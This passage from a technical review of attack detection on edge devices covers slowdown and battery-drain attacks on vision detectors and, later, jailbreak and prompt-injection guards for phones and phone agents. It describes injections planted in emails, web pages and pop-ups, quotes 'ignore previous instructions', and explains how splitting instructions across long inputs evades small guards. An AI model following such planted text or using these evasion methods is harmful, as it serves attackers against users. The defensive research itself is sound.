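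Wang and colleagues measured the effect on two Jetson boards, using NVIDIA's TensorRT software to speed up the models. The last column is for models they trained to resist these attacks.

| Main model and board | Clean image | Attacked image | Attacked image, hardened model |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, Orin NX | 19.2 ms | 87.7 ms | 19.9 ms |
| YOLOv5s, Xavier NX | 30.8 ms | 418.5 ms | 31.0 ms |
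| YOLOv8s, Orin NX | 18.2 ms | 21.7 ms | 18.1 ms |
| YOLOv8s, Xavier NX | 42.2 ms | 45.7 ms | 40.3 ms |

In the earlier car example, sensing, decision and actuation take 40 of the 100 ms. YOLOv5s on the Orin NX normally leaves about 41 ms for the attack detector. Under attack, the system misses the deadline by about 28 ms even without the attack detector. YOLOv8s barely slows down, but existing attacks mainly target older models such as YOLOv5, so a new attack might slow it more.

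An attack detector can make this kind of overload easier. The device meets its deadline if

q × n² + l × n < T − M − D

where n is the number of boxes, q is the time factor for comparing boxes, and l is the time to move one box's data between the GPU and the CPU. T is the time per frame, M is the neural network's time and D is the attack detector's time if it runs in series. Solving for n gives the largest number of boxes the device can handle:

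n = [−l + √(l² + 4q(T − M − D))] / (2q)

Wang and colleagues print this formula without D or the first −l, and with a minus sign before the 4. Their version can't be right, because more available time would lower the limit.

Suppose the device has 33.3 ms per frame, the neural network takes 20 ms, l is 1 microsecond and q is 1 nanosecond. Without an attack detector, the device can handle about 3,200 boxes per frame. With an 8 ms detector, the limit falls to about 1,900, so the attacker needs about 40% fewer phantom objects to make the device miss its deadline.

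Attackers can also try to make more of a network's activations non-zero, which increases computing time and energy use on hardware that skips multiplications by zero. This attack first worked on language models. Wang and colleagues note that it has less effect on vision models, because most of their activations are usually non-zero already.

### Draining the battery through the detector

An attacker can keep triggering a cascade's compute-intensive stage by deliberately sending inputs that look suspicious, just as an attacker can trigger a slow cleaning step on every input.

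Suppose the battery-powered doorway camera described earlier ran a second check on one harmless picture in 1,000, and each of these checks used 1.6 J, the estimate for PatchBlock. The batteries would last about 46 days instead of 53, ignoring the first check's energy and the second processor's standby power. If someone left a printed pattern in view that triggered the second check on every picture, the batteries would last about 8.5 hours.

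Limiting the number of energy-intensive checks would prevent this. The camera normally makes about four an hour. With a limit of ten an hour, the batteries would last about 38 days even under constant attack. But the camera would need a rule for handling suspicious pictures after it reached the limit. An intruder might use up the hour's checks with one pattern and then walk in with another.

### Hardening the main model

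Wang and colleagues defended against phantom objects with adversarial training instead of a detector. They focused the training on the background, because attacks create phantoms there most easily, and used the board's box limit to decide how far to take it. The training raised the model's frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second on a Jetson Orin NX.

The drawback is lower accuracy on clean images. These results are mean average precision across all object types for YOLOv5s under one of the three attacks tested.

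| Images | Clean, original model | Clean, hardened model | Attacked, original model | Attacked, hardened model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC (everyday photographs) | 73.3 | 68.9 | 4.5 | 53.3 |
| COCO (more varied photographs) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 7.9 | 36.7 |
| BDD (driving) | 50.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 | 26.5 |

On driving images, the hardened model loses almost a third of its accuracy. By the earlier formula for cleaning images, it would improve overall accuracy only if roughly 42% of the images were attacked, compared with about 8% for VOC. A car maker might accept some loss to avoid missed deadlines, but a loss this large could cause more accidents than the attacks.

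Similar training can protect against patches. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *PBCAT* that their method improved detection accuracy by 29.7% over earlier defences against one printed-texture attack. A hardened model has no separate detector for an attacker to evade or delay, but it doesn't warn anyone of an attack.

### Fixed-time checks and time limits

A simpler way to prevent overload is to limit the number of candidate boxes. Wang and colleagues point out that the limit is hard to choose. A high limit still lets many phantom boxes through, while a low one may discard boxes around real people on a crowded street. The device could also treat an unusually high box count as a sign of attack, although crowds would cause false alarms.

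Some main models avoid the problem by design. DETR, a transformer-based object detector, outputs a fixed number of boxes, such as 100, and doesn't need to remove duplicates. In Wang and colleagues' preliminary tests on an Orin NX, DETR took about as long on images with many objects as on images with few. They didn't report a test with images made to slow it down.

An attack detector can work in fixed time too. The Mahalanobis detector does the same arithmetic for every input, and AdvScan compares the same number of samples each time. RobustEdge could always run all three layers. For a blocking check, running every layer doesn't reduce the time available to the rest of the system, because the latency budget has to cover the full run anyway. On a battery-powered device, however, it would use more energy every day to remove a risk that may never arise.

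Even a fixed-time check can run late if the main model is using the GPU they share. Running the check on a separate processor would avoid this. If there is only one processor, the software can run an input check before the main model, so that a slow main model can't delay the check.

A time-out limits the damage from a late check by making the software stop waiting when the time budget runs out. The software should also cancel the remaining work, because otherwise late checks can pile up and delay the next frames. It may not be able to interrupt an operation that the GPU has already started, so a check made of many short steps is easier to stop than one made of a single long step.

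### Failing open or closed

If the detector hasn't finished its check, a device that fails open uses the main model's output anyway, and one that fails closed withholds it. An attacker who can delay the check can exploit either rule, so the choice depends on which failure does less harm.

Let p be the probability that a late check comes from an attack that would also fool the main model. Failing closed does less harm on average if

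p × harm of a missed attack > (1 − p) × harm of a needless block

Suppose one frame in 100,000 comes from such an attack, and the attack always makes the check late. If the check is also late on one harmless frame in 1,000, only about 1% of late checks come from attacks, so failing closed makes sense only if a missed attack does more than 100 times as much harm as a needless block. If a fixed-time check is late on only one harmless frame in a million, about 91% of late checks come from attacks, and failing closed makes sense even if a missed attack does only a tenth as much harm.

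The right response also depends on what the device can do without the output.

| Device | Risk of failing open | Risk of failing closed | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door lock | an intruder gets in | a resident can't get in | keep the door locked, but accept a key or code |
| Alarm camera | an intruder goes unnoticed | the owner gets too many alerts and turns them off | send the owner a picture, but group repeated alerts |
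| Car | the car acts on a wrong output | the car suddenly loses its camera | slow down gently and rely more on other sensors |

The door lock should fail closed only for people coming in, so that residents can still leave in a fire. The car needs a fallback that can bring it to a safe stop without the camera, because it is still moving when the output is withheld.

Some devices could run a smaller fixed-time check when the main one times out, just as the local detector takes over when a server link fails. But an attacker who can force the time-out only has to evade the smaller check, so developers need to test that check separately against adaptive attacks.

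## Checking prompts on phones and personal devices

When the main model is a language model on a phone or laptop, attacks arrive as text or on-screen content instead of altered pixels or printed patches. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The device's owner may attempt a jailbreak but is usually the target of a prompt injection.

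Memory is usually the scarcest resource, because even a small language model has billions of weights, and the phone has to hold them alongside its other apps. Delay matters too. A language model first reads the whole prompt (prefill), then writes its answer one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time (decoding). Users most notice the time to the first word. An attack detector for a language model, or guard, adds to that time if it has to clear the prompt first.

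### Small text classifiers

The lightest kind of separate guard is a classifier that reads the prompt and outputs a score. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) ran a 15-million-parameter classifier on three phones. It took about 135 ms per prompt and caught 94% of harmful prompts, including jailbreaks. Those test sets contained no harmless prompts, so the false-positive rate of 2.9% comes from a separate test on the team's own dataset. The classifier judges whether a request is harmful, so it may well miss an injection that asks for something ordinary, such as forwarding an email.

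In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) trained larger classifiers to detect both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their best model overall, Raudra, has 416 million parameters. On the team's own benchmark, it caught 91.3% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1.9%. On BIPIA, a small set of indirect prompt injections, it caught 86.6% of attacks but flagged 22.4% of harmless texts. Meta's 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 caught 1.5% of the BIPIA attacks.

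Raudra took 19 to 39 ms per prompt, but these are probably server timings. Datta and Rajasekar trained their models on data-centre GPUs and left shrinking them for edge devices to future work. In one set of tests, Raudra averaged 24 ms and the smallest Prompt Guard 2, with 22 million parameters, averaged 16 ms. This small gap suggests fixed overheads took up much of the time. On a phone, model size would probably matter far more. If running time grew in proportion to size, Raudra would take nearly 4 seconds on the phones that ran LiteLMGuard, although an accelerator could reduce this.

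Even simpler classifiers can work on familiar attacks. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) describes a linear text classifier that takes under 1 ms and caught 96% of injections in a test with 524 texts. It also flagged 31 of the 276 harmless texts, or 11%. The smallest Prompt Guard 2 model caught 44% of injections and flagged 5% of the harmless texts, so the two detection rates were measured at different false-positive rates.

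Many small classifiers read only 512 tokens at a time, far fewer than the main model. *GuardNet* (2026) describes an attack that spreads malicious instructions across a long input so that no single part looks suspicious. The attack got past the larger Prompt Guard 2 every time. Checking an 8,000-token document in 512-token pieces would take 16 runs, or about 2.2 seconds at 135 ms each, and could still miss instructions split between pieces. Raudra can read 8,192 tokens at once.

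### Compressed guard language models

A guard can also be a language model that writes its verdict. Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 was an early example built for phones. To make it, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, 2024) started with a 2.8 GB model, removed 4 of its 16 layers, narrowed the others and quantized the weights to 4 bits. The guard needs only 20 of the model's 128,000 possible output tokens, so they cut the final layer to those 20. They then trained the result to imitate a guard with 8 billion parameters.

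The finished model takes up 440 MB. On a Motorola phone's CPU, it produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and then at least 30 tokens a second. Its F1-score in English was 0.904, slightly better than the uncompressed 1B guard's 0.899. It flagged 8.4% of harmless English conversations and 13.5% of German ones. It detects harmful content rather than injections specifically, and Fedorov and colleagues warn that a prompt injection could bypass the guard itself.

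Later guards cover more kinds of attack. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that detects both jailbreaks and injections. Its median latency was 14.3 ms in one server set-up and 32.8 ms in another, so even server timings of the same model can differ by a factor of two.

*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) introduces a guard for phone agents, which are models that operate apps by tapping and typing. Before each action, the guard reads the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action and up to three earlier steps. It also keeps a short note of what the user has authorised, because the evidence may have left the screen many steps ago. For example, it can compare a payment's recipient with a phone number the agent read earlier in a message.

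On a Snapdragon 8 Elite phone chip, the fastest version of MobileGrail, with 2 billion parameters, took a median of 4.7 seconds per action, and one action in ten took more than 7.4 seconds. It recognised and blocked 71.4% of harmful actions, let 19.0% through and interrupted 14.3% of harmless tasks. The paper's headline detection rate of 76.2% comes from a version with further training that was not timed on the phone. Checking with the cloud model Gemini 3.8 Flash from the same phone took 5.1 seconds and caught 95.5% of harmful actions, but required sending every screen to a server.

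General-purpose models are less reliable detectors. Wu and Maslowski (2025), in *CourtGuard*, asked three models small enough to run on a local computer to identify prompt injections, using 5,000 emails that contained injections and 330 harmless prompts with words that often appear in attacks. They also tried a "court", in which one copy of the model argues that the text is harmless, another argues that it is an attack, and a third decides.

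| Model | Injected emails caught, direct | Harmless prompts flagged, direct | Injected emails caught, court | Harmless prompts flagged, court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 17.4% | 0.9% | 25.6% | 0.9% |
| llama-3.3-8b | 59.8% | 9.4% | 14.9% | 5.5% |
| gemma3-12b | 95.7% | 41.5% | 73.8% | 26.4% |

The trigger words make the harmless prompts unusually difficult, but gemma3-12b also flagged 58% of the harmless prompts in a more general benchmark. The court lowered its false-positive rate but missed many more attacks. It also needs three runs instead of one, and Wu and Maslowski note that a single run on a local computer can take several seconds.

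A guard model may not need to generate text to give a verdict. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (Narendra, 2026) read the verdict from guard models' internal values instead, which was over three times as fast on average and raised accuracy by 16.4 percentage points. MobileGrail would gain less speed because it spends about half its time reading the input and must also write its note for the next step.

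### Probes on the main model's hidden states

A probe avoids a second model altogether. It is a small classifier that reads the main model's hidden states, which are the activations that pass from one layer to the next. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses the formula

z = w·h + b

where h is the hidden state at one layer, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. A higher z means that the model has more likely read an injection. The probe takes h at the end of prefill, before the main model writes its first token. With 3,072 numbers in h, the probe needs only 3,072 multiply-and-add operations and about 12 KB for its weights.

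*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) points out that such estimates are a lower bound, because they leave out the resources needed to keep hidden states in memory and move them. The app also needs access to those states, which a model built into the phone's operating system may not provide.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts produce different patterns in GPT-J, LLaMA, Mistral and Mamba2. They then used the patterns to skip the most affected layers of an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training. This blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. *SALLIE* (2026) applies a similar method to text and images in a single run, which could suit an agent that reads screenshots.

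However, a probe may learn to detect the position, length or formatting of a text during training instead of the injection itself. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) warns of this problem, though it cites AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 for probes on multi-turn agents.

A detector can also have a high AUROC but a low detection rate, as with the image detectors described earlier. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), one probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 attacks at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms. Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion. The thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced false alarm rates of 19% to 20%.

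False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because the probe can raise one at any step of a task. If the probe has an independent 1% chance of flagging each harmless step, it interrupts about 18% of harmless 20-step tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰).

Updating the main model can shift the detector's false-positive rate even if the AUROC hardly changes, according to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026). Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the rate back to within 4% of its target. A phone maker would have to reset the threshold before releasing each model update.

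The following table compares the three designs. The detection figures come from different tests, so they don't rank the guards.

| Guard | Memory | Delay | Where timed | Detection | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard (classifier) | about 60 MB at 32 bits | 135 ms | phones | 94% of harmful prompts | 2.9% |
| Raudra (classifier) | about 830 MB at 16 bits | 19 to 39 ms | probably a server | 91.3% of attacks | 1.9% |
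| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 (language model) | 440 MB | up to 2.5 s to first token | phone CPU | F1-score of 0.904 | 8.4% |
| MobileGrail, 2B (language model) | 3.9 GB | 4.7 s | phone chip | 71.4% of harmful actions | 14.3% of tasks |
| Linear probe | about 12 KB | close to zero | not timed on a phone | AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 | depends on threshold |

### What fits in a phone's memory

Suppose a phone has 8 GB of memory, and its operating system and other apps need 5 GB. That leaves 3 GB for the main model and the guard. A main model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs

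3 billion × 4 / 8 = 1.5 GB

for its weights. It also needs a cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far. If the model has 28 layers and stores two lists of 1,024 16-bit numbers per layer, each token takes up

2 × 28 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 115 KB

A conversation of 4,000 tokens therefore needs 0.46 GB of memory, which brings the main model's total to 1.96 GB and leaves 1.04 GB for the guard.

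| Guard | Memory needed | Memory left |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 12 KB | 1.04 GB |
| LiteLMGuard | 0.06 GB | 0.98 GB |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 0.44 GB | 0.60 GB |
| Raudra | 0.83 GB | 0.21 GB |
| MobileGrail, 1.6B | 1.18 GB | 0.14 GB too little |
| MobileGrail, 2B | 3.94 GB | 2.90 GB too little |

The first four figures cover only the weights, so total memory use is higher. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that the two small Prompt Guard 2 models used 1.04 to 1.90 GB of GPU memory.

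MobileGrail's memory figures were measured, but they may also be too low. When Zhang and colleagues stored the smaller version's weights in 4 bits instead of 8, the guard's process used only 0.04 GB less memory, while the whole phone used about 0.6 GB less. The process figure therefore probably leaves out memory used by the accelerator.

Loading the guard model only when needed would free memory between checks. Reading Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 from storage at 2 GB a second would add about 0.2 seconds each time. But the phone would still need enough memory for both models during the check, unless it also unloaded the main model.

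### Checking while the main model works

A guard that reads only the prompt can start at the same time as the main model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *HE-Guardrail* that a guard using hidden states can also run during or just after prefill. A guard that checks the finished answer has to wait until the main model has written it.

If the guard and the main model run in parallel on separate processors, as with the car's detector, the user waits only for the slower one, even if the software holds back the answer until the guard clears the prompt. If the main model takes 1.5 seconds to produce its first word, LiteLMGuard would add no delay. Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 would add up to 1 second, instead of 2.5 if it ran first, and the main model could start writing its answer during that second.

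The software can hold back text but can't always undo an action, so Wu and Maslowski limit parallel checks to applications that don't change a database or anything else before the verdict. A phone agent could read a page during the check, but it would have to wait for the verdict before sending a message or making a payment.

Running the guard and the main model in parallel saves little time when both share one chip. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, so two prompts that take 1.5 and 2.5 seconds to read separately take about 4 seconds together, which is no faster than running the guard first.

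Decoding depends more on memory speed, because the chip has to read nearly all of a model's weights for every token. Zhang and colleagues found that moving from 8-bit to 4-bit weights made decoding 43% to 48% faster but hardly changed prefill speed. If the phone's memory delivers 45 GB a second, the 1.5 GB main model can write at most 30 tokens a second. With a 1 GB guard writing alongside it at the same speed, each model could write at most 18.

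Running the guard on the CPU and the main model on an accelerator helps with prefill, but on most phones both processors share memory. Overlapping one model's prefill with the other's decoding may work better, since prefill and decoding strain different parts of the chip.

### Phone agents and injected screen content

*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six phone agents on 142 tasks in 13 Android apps. The user's request was always harmless, but the researchers planted instructions in emails, web pages, social media posts, stored files or tool output. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out at least part of it, and excluded runs in which the agent never reached the planted text.

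The attack success rate ranged from 40.4% for MAI-UI-8B, the smallest agent, to 66.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. MAI-UI-8B failed to reach the planted text in 53 tasks, compared with 12 for Gemini 3 Pro, so its lower rate doesn't necessarily mean it resists attacks better. All the models ran on servers or through cloud services, so these results don't measure what a phone's own processor could do.

The researchers also tried two defences on Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model than a phone could hold.

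| Defence | Attack success | Harmless task completed | Runs that stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 46.8% | 2 |
| Instruction not to trust app content | 37.0% | 47.2% | 20 |
| Instruction, injection scanner and action check | 35.7% | 45.2% | 24 |

The scanner and action check added little to the simple instruction. Chen and colleagues found that scanners worked well on obvious commands such as "ignore previous instructions" but poorly on text that looked like normal app content. A message asking the agent to add a recipient to an email may contain no suspicious words, so a guard has to compare the agent's action with the user's request.

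Zhang and colleagues tested the MobileGrail guard with a 27-billion-parameter agent on GhostEI-Bench, a set of 110 tasks with misleading pop-ups and notifications. With the guard, fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58 because the agent could continue after a warning. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18 because the guard stopped some attacks only after they had begun.

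Newer agents may have less need for a guard. Without one, GPT-6-Luna fully carried out 2 of the attacks in this benchmark, compared with 27 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

MobileGrail takes an average of 5.1 seconds per check, which would add about 100 seconds to a 20-step task, and the check can't finish until the agent has proposed its action. The agent in the test would need 13.5 GB for its weights alone at 4 bits, so on most phones the agent would have to run on a server. That server would receive the screen contents even if the guard stayed on the device.
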